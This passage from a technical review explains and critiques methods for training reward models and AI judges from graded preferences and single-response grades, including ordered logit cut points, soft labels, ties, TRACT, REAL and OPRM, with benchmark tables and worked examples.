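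The two losses are otherwise closely related. The probability of the strongest label is $\sigma(d-\zeta_K)$, so the ordered logit's loss for a "much better" pair equals a margin loss whose margin is the highest cut point. For weaker labels, the margin loss is the negative log probability that the preference is at least as strong as the label indicates, while the ordered logit's loss also includes an upper limit on that strength. Llama 2's margins can therefore be interpreted as cut points, although Meta fixed them by hand and left out the upper limits.

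Afsharrad and colleagues also adapt the all-threshold loss, which adds a logistic penalty for each of the 2K cut points. With the cut points above and $d = 1$, the six penalties add up to 1.46 for "slightly better" and 3.46 for "much better". But their printed formula puts the labels 0 and 1 in the same interval and leaves no label for differences above the highest cut point. If their code follows this formula, their results understate how well the loss can perform.

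Like other models with a single score, this model can't distinguish pairs that raters disagree on from pairs they consider tied. The consistency theorem for the all-threshold loss also doesn't cover this model.

### Why the cut points need a penalty

Without a penalty, training may have no finite solution. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model places every training pair in the correct interval, multiplying all rewards and cut points by any number above 1 lowers the loss, which approaches zero as the multiplier grows. In the example, the grade "slightly better" has a probability of 0.24 when $d = 1$. Multiplying everything by 10 puts the difference at 10, between cut points at 5 and 15, and raises the probability to 0.99 without changing the order of the responses. The plain Bradley–Terry loss has the same problem when a model ranks every training pair correctly.

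Their remedy adds $\lambda\sum_k \zeta_k^2$ to the loss, which penalizes large cut points. In their experiments without the penalty, cut points and rewards kept growing throughout training. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 or 1, both settled, and rewards on new pairs stayed roughly between −2 and 2.

They also state that the penalty guarantees a finite solution, but this is too strong. A "much better" pair has no upper cut point, so a larger reward difference always lowers its loss, even with the cut points fixed. If a network can increase the difference for these pairs without affecting the others, the formula doesn't limit how large it can become.

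A further theorem shows that a symmetric model needs only K cut points instead of 2K. A model is symmetric if, at any reward difference, swapping the two responses only reverses the sign of the labels. "Much better" at difference $d$ must then be as likely as "much worse" at $-d$, so $\sigma(d-\zeta_K) = \sigma(\zeta_{-K}+d)$ and therefore $\zeta_{-K} = -\zeta_K$. The same argument applies to each inner pair of cut points.

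Annotators may break this symmetry if they favour the response they read first or last. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second response won 41.6 percent of comparisons and the first won 36.5 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second response may have been fresher in annotators' minds, or that stronger language models wrote it more often. Asymmetric cut points could keep an effect of reading order out of the rewards. If stronger models are the reason, though, the difference belongs in the rewards, and asymmetric cut points might remove some of it.

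### Benchmark results

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama, Mistral and Zephyr) on each of HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, giving six settings. They tested every loss in each setting on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which checks whether a reward model detects subtle differences and is robust to changes in style. The table shows their published scores, averaged over the six settings, and how often each loss came first.

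| Loss | RewardBench mean | Settings won | RM-Bench mean | Settings won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, symmetric | 0.785 | 3 | 0.638 | 4 |
| Ordered logit, asymmetric | 0.751 | 0 | 0.601 | 0 |
| All-threshold | 0.753 | 0 | 0.607 | 1 |
| Margin | 0.754 | 0 | 0.628 | 1 |
| Scaled | 0.768 | 2 | 0.620 | 0 |
| Soft label | 0.738 | 1 | 0.599 | 0 |

The symmetric ordered logit has the best average on both benchmarks, but it leads the next loss by only 1.7 points on RewardBench and 1.0 on RM-Bench. The results also vary a lot between settings. For Llama on HelpSteer2, it beats the best of the three older adjustments by 4.1 points on RewardBench, but for Zephyr on the same data, it trails soft labels by 3.9 points.

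Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. The researchers also chose $\lambda$ separately for each model and dataset. With weak penalties, the cut points moved in sudden jumps, and the researchers excluded model versions saved during a jump. They applied this filter only to the ordinal methods.

The benchmark tables leave out the plain Bradley–Terry loss, which ignores preference strength. They can therefore show which way of using strength works best, but not how much a developer gains from using it at all.

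### Are the errors really 87 percent smaller?

Afsharrad and colleagues compare the symmetric ordered logit with plain Bradley–Terry in a separate analysis of mistakes on RewardBench, using Llama trained on HelpSteer2. The plain model made 433 mistakes and the ordered logit made 282, or 35 percent fewer. The researchers measured the size of each mistake as the reward of the worse response minus the reward of the better one. The average was 3.827 for the plain model and 0.501 for the ordered logit, which is 87 percent lower, and they conclude that the ordered logit makes much less severe errors.

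They compare rewards without adjusting for each model's scale. Dividing all of a model's rewards by 10 would cut the average size of its mistakes by 90 percent without changing any rankings. The plain loss sets no particular range for rewards. One model that Wang and colleagues trained with the scaled loss gave rewards from −33.50 to 2.654 on RewardBench. A penalty kept the ordered logit's rewards small.

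The largest mistakes also suggest that the two models' rewards differ in scale. They were about 20 for the plain model and about 2.5 for the ordered logit, but each is roughly five times that model's average mistake. A fairer test would divide each mistake by the model's typical reward difference on pairs it ranks correctly.

A difference of 20 is still a sign of trouble in a plain Bradley–Terry model, since it implies near certainty about a wrong answer. But the cause may be long training rather than the lack of data on preference strength. Afsharrad and colleagues trained for eight passes over the data, while Meta trained its Llama 2 reward models for only one because longer training could lead to overfitting. Adding a penalty on large rewards to the plain loss would show how much of the overconfidence comes from ignoring preference strength.

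The fall in the number of mistakes doesn't depend on scale, but it is hard to reconcile with the benchmark table. With 282 mistakes in 2,985 tasks, the ordered logit would be right 90.6 percent of the time, yet it scores below 90 percent in three of the benchmark's four categories. The two analyses may have used different versions of the model.

### Can the model predict strength?

The ordered logit can also predict the label itself. On 448 new HelpSteer2 pairs, its mean absolute error was 1.06 steps, as noted earlier, and 72.5 percent of its predictions were within one step of the right label. For comparison, Afsharrad and colleagues froze reward models trained with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses, then fitted cut points to them. The best of these had an error of 1.725 steps, and none came within one step on more than half the pairs. The team concludes that rewards and cut points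 have to be learned together.

Guessing 0 every time would give a lower error than any of the three frozen models, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. Based on the label shares and standard deviation that Wang and colleagues published for the full dataset, that guess would have a mean absolute error of about 1.40. The joint model's error is about a quarter lower.

The frozen models probably did so badly because the researchers fitted the cut points on the same pairs used to train the rewards. A model that has partly memorised its training pairs gives them larger reward differences than new ones, so the cut points end up in the wrong places for new pairs. The margin model's error was 0.994 on the training pairs and 2.181 on the new ones. Fitting its cut points on separate pairs would better test whether joint training is necessary.

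Wang and colleagues dropped the 22 percent of HelpSteer2 comparisons whose ratings averaged to 0. The number of pairs suggests that Afsharrad and colleagues kept them. Their model treats a 0 as "about equal or unsure", although in these data it reflects disagreement among annotators.

### Wrong strengths and wrong directions

To test how bad labels affect the ordered logit, Afsharrad and colleagues corrupted varying shares of the HelpSteer2 training labels. In the first test, they moved each corrupted label one step up or down at random. The RewardBench average was 0.843 with clean labels and 0.846 with every label moved. In the second test, they replaced labels with random ones from −3 to 3. The average fell to 0.804 with a quarter of the labels replaced, 0.757 with half, and 0.532, close to chance, with all of them.

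The paper describes the first kind of noise as systematic and credits the learned cut points with absorbing it. But its steps go up and down equally often, so they don't imitate an annotator who always exaggerates. A single step also can't reverse a preference, because it can turn "slightly better" into a 0 but not into "slightly worse".

The result may also mean that exact preference strengths matter little for ranking. If a model ranks responses just as well after every strength has shifted by a step, it could be learning mostly from which response was preferred. Training a plain Bradley–Terry model, which ignores strength, on the same pairs would help settle this.

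The test also gives a rough idea of how much results vary between training runs. With 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the labels moved, the RewardBench averages were 0.828, 0.829, 0.808 and 0.846. More noise didn't consistently make the model worse, so much of this spread is probably chance. The spread is about as wide as the gaps between the losses in many of the six settings.

### Strength as a share of the population

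Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give soft labels the statistical model that Afsharrad and colleagues found missing. They turn each label into a number $Z$ between 0 and 1, such as 0 for "worse", 0.5 for "same" and 1 for "better". Their only assumption is that these numbers are right on average:

$$E[Z \mid x, y, y'] = P(y \succ y' \mid x)$$

The right side is the share of the whole population that prefers $y$. Liu and colleagues call the assumption "wisdom of the crowd", after a 1907 report on a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight. The assumption likewise allows a single annotator to be far off, as long as the errors cancel out across annotators.

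Suppose 80 percent of people prefer $y$. With two labels, a randomly chosen annotator says "better" with probability 0.8. With three labels, the assumption holds if the annotator says "better" with probability 0.6 and "same" with probability 0.4, because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. With five evenly spaced labels, it holds if the annotator chooses 0.75 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2. The mean label is 0.8 in all three cases, but the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.06 to 0.01.

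The soft-label loss is linear in $Z$, so its expected value depends on $Z$ only through its mean. All three scales would therefore lead to the same reward model with unlimited data, but the finer scales contain less noise for the model to fit when data is limited.

Liu and colleagues prove a version of this using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter bound on the gap between the loss on training data and the loss on new data. The proof requires that the coarser label can be produced from the finer one by a random draw whose average equals the finer label. For example, a 0.75 becomes "better" (1) with probability 0.75 and "worse" (0) otherwise. This always works when the coarser scale has only the labels 0 and 1, so any scale that meets the assumption has a complexity no higher than that of plain preferences.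 The theorem compares bounds, so it doesn't guarantee that each reward model will be better.

The researchers trained two small language models, with 1 and 2 billion parameters, on about 80,000 pairs. A larger reward model supplied a probability for each pair, and the researchers drew labels from these probabilities on scales with two, three and five levels. They also trained the models on the probabilities themselves. The table gives the accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over five runs.

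| Labels | 1-billion model | 2-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a middle label raised scores by about 3.4 points for both models. Two more levels added 0.8 points for the smaller model and almost nothing for the larger one. On new pairs from the training dataset, scores differed by at most half a point across the four kinds of label.

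The researchers generated the labels in this experiment to meet the theorem's assumption, rather than collecting them from people. The results therefore support the theorem's prediction but can't show whether human grades meet that assumption.

### When the assumption fails

Annotators may use "slightly better" to describe the size of an improvement instead of the number of people who would agree. Nearly everyone may prefer a small improvement, such as Whitfill and Slocum's spelling correction. If 99 percent of people prefer the corrected response and every annotator marks it "slightly better", a developer who codes this label as 0.75 gets a reward difference of 1.10. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the correct difference would be 4.60.

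The biased result may be more useful, because reinforcement learning needs rewards that reflect the size of an improvement. Strength labels that measure size violate Liu and colleagues' assumption, but they provide the information that plain preferences lack. Developers therefore have to decide which of the two meanings annotators should use.

Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators in the guidelines that "slightly better" means 75 percent of the population would prefer the response. Liu and colleagues don't test whether people can estimate such shares. A developer could instead keep the existing guidelines and measure the shares by showing a sample of "slightly better" pairs to other people and counting how many choose the same response.

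The two meanings partly overlap. Meta's annotators agreed more often on pairs with a clear difference, so strong labels tend to go with broad agreement. If annotators avoid the extreme labels, training with the soft-label loss shrinks the reward differences but still gives the better response in each pair the higher reward. Bias that depends on the kind of response causes more serious errors. For example, annotators who always call longer answers "much better" will teach the model to overrate length, whatever numbers the developer assigns to the labels.

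### Ties

The simplest graded comparison has three labels: better, worse and tied. Rao and Kupper proposed a model for it in 1967, which adds a number $\lambda \ge 1$ to the Bradley–Terry formula (unrelated to the penalty weight above):

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)}+\lambda\,e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma(d-\log\lambda)$$

This is the symmetric ordered logit with K = 1 and cut points at $\pm\log\lambda$. If $\lambda = 2$ and the rewards are equal, a win, a loss and a tie each have a probability of one third. If $\lambda = 2$ and $d = 1$, the probabilities are 0.58 for a win, 0.16 for a loss and 0.27 for a tie. At $\lambda = 1$, ties disappear and the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

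Liu and colleagues prefer to code a tie as 0.5 in the soft-label loss, so that the loss for a tie is lowest when the two rewards are equal. They argue that a reward model doesn't need to predict how often people call a tie, and that developers would have to tune $\lambda$, plus more constants for longer scales. The second objection is now much weaker, because Afsharrad and colleagues learn the cut points during training.

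In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. On new pairs from the same dataset, making half the training pairs ties raised accuracy from 92.2 to 93.4 percent for the smaller model and from 93.6 to 95.3 percent for the larger one. On RewardBench, the smaller model did best with 75 percent ties and the larger one with 25 percent, but neither gained more than 2 points over training without ties. Both models failed when trained only on ties, because giving every response the same reward then minimises the loss.

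Ties had a clearer effect on confidence. Liu and colleagues measured the soft-label loss, which rises sharply when a model is confidently wrong, against the larger reward model's probabilities. Replacing a quarter of the pairs with ties cut this loss from 1.04 to 0.33 for the smaller model and from 6.48 to 0.60 for the larger one. Training on a tie keeps two rewards close together, whereas training on a plain preference only pushes them apart.

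Developers who drop close pairs lose this restraint, and they drop more pairs as their language models improve. As Meta trained better versions of Llama 2, annotators marked a growing share of comparisons "negligibly better" or "unsure".

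## How do reward models and AI judges learn from grades of single responses?

A model trained on grades of single responses can assess a response on its own, without the second response that a graded comparison requires. Developers need this when they discard every response graded below 4 or choose among responses to different prompts. The training methods differ mainly in how they penalise a wrong grade.

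### Four ways to penalise a wrong grade

Squared error treats a grade as a number. The model outputs one number, and the loss is the squared difference between it and the true grade, as in the HelpSteer2 reward model. Cross-entropy treats the grades as K unordered labels. The model outputs a probability $p_k$ for each grade, and the loss is $-\log p_g$, where $g$ is the true grade. Developers usually train AI judges with cross-entropy because language models already use it to learn to predict text, and the judge outputs its grade as text.

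An expected-grade loss starts from the same probabilities but squares the distance between their mean and the true grade:

$$\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} k\,p_k - g\Big)^2$$

A threshold loss adds the cross-entropies of the K−1 yes/no answers. The table compares the four losses when the true grade is 5 and the model predicts a 4 or a 1. For the three losses that use probabilities, the model gives the wrong grade a probability of 0.9 and the true grade 0.1.

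| Loss | Penalty for predicting 4 | Penalty for predicting 1 | Depends on distance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 16 | Yes |
| Cross-entropy | 2.30 | 2.30 | No |
| Expected-grade loss | 0.81 | 12.96 | Yes |
| Threshold loss | 2.30 | 9.21 | Yes |

Of the four losses, only cross-entropy ignores how far a predicted grade is from the correct one. If the correct grade is 5, squared error and the expected-grade loss both penalise a prediction of 1 sixteen times as heavily as a prediction of 4. The threshold loss penalises it four times as heavily, because a 1 is on the wrong side of four thresholds instead of one.

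With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimizing cross-entropy recovers the raters' actual distribution of grades, even though the loss ignores how far apart the grades are. That distance matters when data are limited or the model can't fit every response, because the loss then determines which mistakes remain.

The expected-grade loss has two weaknesses. It constrains only the mean, so if the true grade is 3, a model that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5 has a loss of 0. It also corrects confident mistakes slowly. Suppose the true grade is 5, but the model assigns a probability of 0.999 to grade 1 and 0.001 to grade 5. Raising the model's raw output for grade 5 lowers the cross-entropy at a rate of 1.00 but the expected-grade loss at a rate of only 0.03, because a small change to a tiny probability barely moves the mean. Adding cross-entropy to the expected-grade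 loss helps with both problems.

### TRACT: expected grades with written reasoning

Developers can compute an AI judge's expected grade from the probabilities it assigns to each digit, without adding a layer to the model. Michal Lukasik and colleagues proposed this method, called RAIL, in 2024. In 2025 they added RAFT (regression-aware fine-tuning), which trains the judge with the expected-grade loss.

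Neither method has the judge write out its reasoning before grading, which often improves its grades. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) combine the two ideas in *TRACT*, which trains a judge in two stages:

1. They train a language model on about 100,000 examples from Feedback Collection, a dataset in which GPT-4 wrote the responses, the reasoning and the grades from 1 to 5. The loss is cross-entropy on the reasoning and the grade, plus the expected-grade loss.
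2. The trained model writes its own reasoning for every example. The researchers throw away the grade it gives, attach the original grade instead, and train a fresh copy of the starting model on the result with the same loss.

The second stage is necessary because a judge in use has to grade from its own reasoning, not GPT-4's. After the first stage, the root mean squared error on the training examples was 0.12 grades when the model was given GPT-4's reasoning, but 0.63 when it was given its own. GPT-4's text probably reveals the grade, so the model learns to rely on any reasoning it is given. After the second stage, the error was 0.45 whether the model was given the reasoning used in training or newly written reasoning.

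Chiang and colleagues tested the judges on four sets of graded responses: Feedback Bench, which resembles the training data, and FLASK, Vicuna Bench and MT Bench, which differ from it more. They measured the Pearson correlation between the judges' grades and the reference grades, which is 1 when the paired grades lie exactly on a rising straight line. The table gives averages over the four sets for judges trained from Mistral-7B.

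| Reasoning used in training | Loss | Grade read as | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-entropy | One digit | 0.488 |
| None | Expected-grade (RAFT) | Expected grade | 0.623 |
| GPT-4's | Cross-entropy | One digit | 0.557 |
| GPT-4's | Both | Expected grade | 0.556 |
| The model's own | Cross-entropy | One digit | 0.521 |
| The model's own | Cross-entropy | Expected grade | 0.617 |
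| The model's own | Both (TRACT) | Expected grade | 0.650 |

TRACT has the highest correlation. It also beats Prometheus-2-7B, an open judge of the same size trained on additional data, which reached 0.591. With Llama-3.1-8B as the starting model, TRACT's correlation was about 0.10 higher than that of the usual training with reasoning and cross-entropy.

More of the improvement comes from how the grade is read than from the loss. For models trained on their own reasoning with cross-entropy, switching from one digit to the expected grade raised the correlation by 0.096. Adding the expected-grade loss raised it by another 0.033. Part of the first gain comes from less noise, because the judges that answered with one digit drew it at random from their probabilities. Averaging several answers also helped these judges, although TRACT with a single answer still did better than the usual training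 with several.

Using the expected grade can improve one measure and worsen another. When another team later applied it to Prometheus-2-7B, the Pearson correlation rose from 0.591 to 0.607, but Kendall's τ, which measures how often two responses come out in the right order, fell from 0.493 to 0.478. The expected grade separates responses that used to tie, which may lower τ when their reference grades are also tied.

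### REAL: a reward for coming close

TRACT treats all the reasoning that the model wrote in its first stage as equally good. Reinforcement learning can instead make useful reasoning more likely. The usual reward for a judge is 1 for exactly the right grade and 0 for anything else, so if the true grade is 5, a 4 earns no more than a 1. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a reward that depends on distance in *REAL*, a paper at the ICML 2026 conference. Writing $\hat y$ for the expected grade after reading the prompt $x$ and the reasoning $c$, and $g$ for the true grade, the reward is

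$$r = -(\hat y - g)^2 + \lambda \log p(g \mid x, c)$$

The first term is the expected-grade loss with its sign reversed, and the second is the log-probability of the true grade. Suppose the true grade is 5 and the judge answers 5 after each of two different pieces of reasoning. After the first, the judge gives a 5 a probability of 0.9 and a 4 a probability of 0.1. After the second, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. A reward based on the written digit is the same for both, but the squared errors of the expected grades are 0.01 and 0.04, so REAL rewards the first more.

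Training updates both the judge's reasoning and the probabilities it assigns to the grade digits. For each prompt, the judge writes 16 pieces of reasoning, and training makes a piece more likely if it earns more than the average of the others. Training can adjust the digit probabilities directly because the true grade is known. The reward depends on the model's own parameters, contrary to what standard reinforcement learning assumes, so Zhang and colleagues derive a gradient that includes this dependence.

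They trained the judges on Feedback Collection and tested them on the same four sets as TRACT. The table gives the mean Pearson correlations.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 0.556 | 0.619 | 0.626 |
| TRACT | 0.632 | 0.631 | Not tested |
| Reinforcement learning, exact grade only | 0.641 | 0.632 | Not tested |
| REAL | 0.679 | 0.670 | 0.710 |

The gains over TRACT come from the test sets that differ from the training data. For Mistral, the correlation rose from 0.521 to 0.593 on MT Bench but fell from 0.939 to 0.932 on Feedback Bench.

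Distance explains only part of REAL's advantage. Zhang and colleagues also tried JEPO, which rewards the log-probability of the right grade and ignores how far off the other grades are. With Mistral, JEPO reached 0.663, REAL without its log-probability term reached 0.660, and the full version of REAL reached 0.679. A reward equal to the negative squared error of the written digit reached 0.634, about the same as TRACT. In these results, rewards based on the judge's probabilities worked better than rewards based on its written digit, whether or not they used distance.

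The size of the gains is also uncertain. With Mistral, RAFT reached 0.623 in *TRACT* but only 0.556 in *REAL*, and this gap is larger than REAL's lead over TRACT. In training, Chiang and colleagues updated a small set of added parameters, while Zhang and colleagues updated the whole model. REAL's lead also depends on sampling a lot of reasoning. REAL reached 0.637 when it sampled four pieces of reasoning per prompt instead of 16.

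GPT-4 supplied the training grades and many of the reference grades, so a high correlation partly shows that a small judge imitates GPT-4 well.

### The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model

TRACT and REAL need a grade for every training response, but most data for reward models consist of preferences between two responses. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) introduces the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM), which learns a distribution over grades from such pairs.

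The prompt asks a language model to score one response from 1 to 9, where 1 to 3 mean bad, 4 to 6 normal and 7 to 9 good. OPRM takes the probabilities of the nine digits and rescales them to add up to 1. It does this separately for both responses in a pair, then computes the probability that the chosen response $y$ would get a higher rating than the rejected response $y'$:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sum_{s=2}^{9} p(s \mid x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{s-1} p(t \mid x,y')$$

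The loss is the negative log of this probability. For example, suppose a scale has three ratings. From lowest to highest, the chosen response has probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the rejected one has 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The chosen response gets the higher rating with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.57, so the loss is 0.56. The two tie with probability 0.30, which also counts as a failure. Training on this loss moves probability towards higher ratings for the chosen response and lower ones for the rejected response.

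OPRM scores a new response by taking the mean of its predicted distribution over a nine-point scale. Unlike a threshold model with fixed cut points, OPRM can represent a divisive response by putting probability at both ends of the scale.

Training on pairs alone doesn't determine what a rating means. A model gets the same loss whether it rates the chosen response 5 and the rejected one 4, or rates them 9 and 1. Chen and colleagues tie the scale to quality by labelling each response bad, normal or good. If the chosen response is good and the rejected one is bad, the loss counts only the probability that the model rates the first from 7 to 9 and the second from 1 to 3.

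This restriction removes any reason to prefer a 9 to a 7, since every good rating already beats every bad one. The researchers therefore enlarge the square block of allowed rating pairs into a triangle, which again rewards the model for rating the two responses further apart. They call the method Region Flooding Tuning. It can train on a mix of labelled pairs and pairs that have only a preference.

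For the main experiments, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on about 130,000 samples. GPT-4o graded each response on several qualities, and the researchers averaged these grades and converted the average to one of the three labels. They changed the label to "bad" for any wrong maths or programming answer. The table shows accuracy for the 32-billion-parameter models on four benchmarks. PPE Preference uses human preferences, PPE Correctness uses answers that can be checked, and RMB mixes comparisons of two responses with choices among five.

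| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 89.9 | 62.2 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 72.7 |
| OPRM | 91.3 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 75.6 | 74.2 |
| OPRM with quality labels | 88.9 | 64.6 | 67.3 | 74.8 | 73.9 |
| OPRM, most probable rating only | 82.6 | 50.6 | 48.6 | 59.7 | 60.4 |

The paper reports that OPRM improves on earlier reward models by 2.9 to 7.4 points. Its mean score is 2.9 points above GPT-4o's (71.3) and 7.4 points above that of an older Skywork reward model (66.8). But the Bradley–Terry model trained from the same starting model also beats both. Changing only the loss added 1.1 to 2.1 points per benchmark, which is a better estimate of what the ordered ratings contribute.

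Using the most probable rating instead of the mean lost 8.7 to 17.5 points, because many responses then tied.

At every model size, quality labels improved scores on both PPE benchmarks and lowered them on RewardBench. Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's labels were noisy for tasks without checkable answers. In a separate test on role-play conversations, six human experts supplied the labels. OPRM with a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.1 percent without these labels and 70.2 percent with them. Bradley–Terry training reached 66.3 percent without the labels and 67.9 percent when the researchers used them to give more weight to pairs with larger quality differences.

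The labels had a clearer effect on what the ratings mean. In a test on 100 good and 100 bad responses selected by experts, training on the labels moved most good responses to ratings of 7 to 9 and most bad ones to 1 to 3. It also cut the average gap between the model's confidence in a quality level and how often it was right from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points. GPT-4o supplied the training labels and helped check the labels for this second test, so the test may favour the model trained on its labels.

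Another experiment compared OPRM with a classifier trained on the same pairs and quality labels. Scoring responses by the classifier's most probable label, out of three, gave an average accuracy of 54.3 percent. Assigning the labels the values 2, 5 and 8 and using their probability-weighted mean as the score gave 70.6 percent, and OPRM reached 73.9 percent. As with TRACT, most of the difference comes from using a mean instead of a single grade. The remaining 3.3 points may come from OPRM's nine ratings or its loss on pairs, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

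### Where equal steps enter

An expected-grade loss depends on the distances between the numbers assigned to grades, as well as their order. This is true of REAL, which uses squared error, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as respecting the "ordinal structure" of grades. They prove that the mean grade, which minimises squared error, also has the highest possible Pearson correlation with the true grades. The proof holds only for a given numbering, because Pearson correlation also depends on distances. It doesn't cover Spearman's correlation or Kendall's τ, which use only order.

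As shown earlier, renumbering the grades can change which response has the higher mean. Two judges that each learned a different numbering perfectly could therefore rank the responses differently, even though each would minimize its own training loss.

Cross-entropy doesn't use the numbers assigned to the grades, so a developer can train with it and choose the spacing between grades afterwards. OPRM's loss on pairs uses only the order of the ratings, so replacing 1 to 9 with any other increasing numbers doesn't change the probability that one response beats another. OPRM treats the steps between ratings as equal when it averages the ratings into one reward.

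This difference between training and scoring can reverse a preference. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer $y'$ to $y$. OPRM can fit this perfectly by always giving $y$ a 5 and giving $y'$ a 6 with probability 0.6 and a 1 with probability 0.4. But the mean rating of $y'$ is then 4.0, so $y$ gets the higher reward. The loss on pairs would be the same if the lower rating of $y'$ were a 4, which would raise its mean to 5.2 and rank it first.

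When Chen and colleagues used ratings from 0 to 9 and made the three quality regions unequal in width, mean accuracy changed only from 73.9 to 73.8 percent. This suggests that the boundaries between regions matter little, but it doesn't show whether the spacing of the grades matters, because the reward was still an average of evenly spaced digits. Neither TRACT nor REAL includes a test with renumbered grades.

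### Has anyone trained a judge on threshold questions?

A threshold layer with separate outputs, as in OR-NN or CORN, would learn the probability of exceeding each grade without assuming how far apart the grades are. A limited search found no reward model or AI judge that uses CORAL, CORN or an ordered logit to learn single-response grades. It also found no direct comparison of these layers with the other three losses. Afsharrad and colleagues learned cut points, but for comparisons of two responses. Thuy and colleagues compared all three threshold methods on text, but to predict the difficulty of exam questions.

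*WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model with ordinal regression on grades from 1 to 4, which come from users' reactions to a chatbot's responses. A response gets a 1 if the user explicitly rejects it, a 2 if the user corrects an error, a 3 if the user engages positively and a 4 if the user expresses explicit satisfaction. *WildReward* uses ordinal regression instead of ordinary regression because ordinal regression doesn't assume equal intervals between grades, and because its probabilities make it possible to filter out uncertain cases.

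An ordered logit can also correct a judge's grades after training. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) recovers a hidden score from the judge's probabilities for each grade. It then rescales this score, adjusts it for other measured features, and fits cut points to human grades. The judge doesn't change, so the method can correct how the judge uses the scale but can't make it detect differences in quality that it missed.

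Threshold questions should help most when a developer wants to accept or reject responses. Response A has a mean grade of 3.70, but 65 percent of raters give it a 4 or a 5. With a cutoff of 4, a judge that predicts the mean grade perfectly would reject Response A even though most raters accept it.

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found a similar problem when AI judges were used to estimate the share of responses that score 7 or higher. With the judges' raw scores, the median error was 24.0 percentage points. Correcting the mean score removed almost all of the error in the mean but left a median error of about 11 points in the share. Directly fitting the yes/no question of whether a response scores 7 or higher reduced the median error in the share to 0.0. A constant estimate that ignored the judge did equally well, so an accurate overall share doesn't show that the judge accepted the right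 responses.

Researchers could compare the four losses directly by training the same language model with each one on HelpSteer2's helpfulness grades. They would need to measure the error at every threshold as well as the ranking, because a model that ranks responses well may still put the boundary between a 3 and a 4 in the wrong place.

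## Are grades or pairwise preferences the better training signal?

A grade rates a single response on a scale that covers every prompt. A pairwise preference only ranks two responses against each other, but it can separate two that would get the same grade. The better format for training a reward model depends on what the developer needs to know and how consistently people grade.

### What each format can identify

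The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so a developer can add any number $c(x)$ to all the rewards for prompt $x$ without changing the loss. Even unlimited comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't determine $c(x)$, so the rewards for different prompts have no common zero.

Even unlimited comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't determine $c(x)$, so the rewards for different prompts have no common zero.

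Grades can fix the level of the scores for each prompt. In an ordered logit, all prompts share the same cut points, so adding a prompt-specific constant $c(x)$ to the scores changes the probability of each grade. Response A, with a score of 2.94, has a 0.65 probability of getting a grade above 3. Adding 1 to its score would raise that probability to 0.83, and enough grades would show that this is too high. A developer can still add a constant to all scores and cut points without changing the probabilities, but it has to be the same for every prompt.

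This only works if raters apply the same standard to every prompt. If they expect more from answers to easy questions, the cut points for prompt $x$ become $\theta_k + c(x)$. The probability of exceeding grade $k$ is then $\sigma(s-\theta_k-c(x))$, and we can't tell from the grades whether the responses were worse or the raters were stricter.

Comparisons can also set the same zero point for all prompts if annotators compare responses to different prompts, because $c(x)$ and $c(x')$ no longer cancel. But annotators then have to decide, for example, whether a good poem is better than a mediocre proof.

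### Turning grades into preferences

Suppose response B gets the grades 1 to 5 with probabilities 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. If one randomly chosen rater grades response A and another grades response B, the two grades are independent. For each grade A can get, we multiply its probability by the probability that B gets a lower one:

$$P(A > B) = 0.10 \times 0.10 + 0.20 \times 0.30 + 0.40 \times 0.70 + 0.25 \times 0.90 = 0.575$$

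The grades tie with probability 0.21, and B gets the higher grade with probability 0.215. If the developer drops the ties, A wins 73 percent of the remaining pairs, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry reward difference of 0.98. If each tie counts as half a win, A wins 68 percent and the difference is 0.75.

These results may not match the choices of people who see both responses. Suppose raters agree about quality and differ only in strictness, so the strictest rater gives each response the lowest grade it receives and the most lenient gives each the highest. The grade distribution for each response can be the same as before, but now 70 percent of raters grade A higher, 30 percent grade the two equally, and nobody grades B higher. A developer needs grades for both responses from the same rater to learn how often people prefer A.

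Preferences can't be turned back into grades. If every rater grades one pair of responses 1 and 2, and another pair 4 and 5, both pairs produce the same unanimous preference.

Coarse scales lose information through ties. If raters could only say whether a response deserves at least a 4, A and B would tie with probability 0.44 instead of 0.21. In HelpSteer2, about 27 percent of pairs have equal helpfulness grades. Annotators still preferred one response in almost half of these pairs, so the grades omit a preference in about 12 percent of all pairs. Some of these preferences may reflect little difference in quality, because annotators had instructions to choose the shorter response if they considered the two tied in every other way.

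### Testing both formats on the same responses

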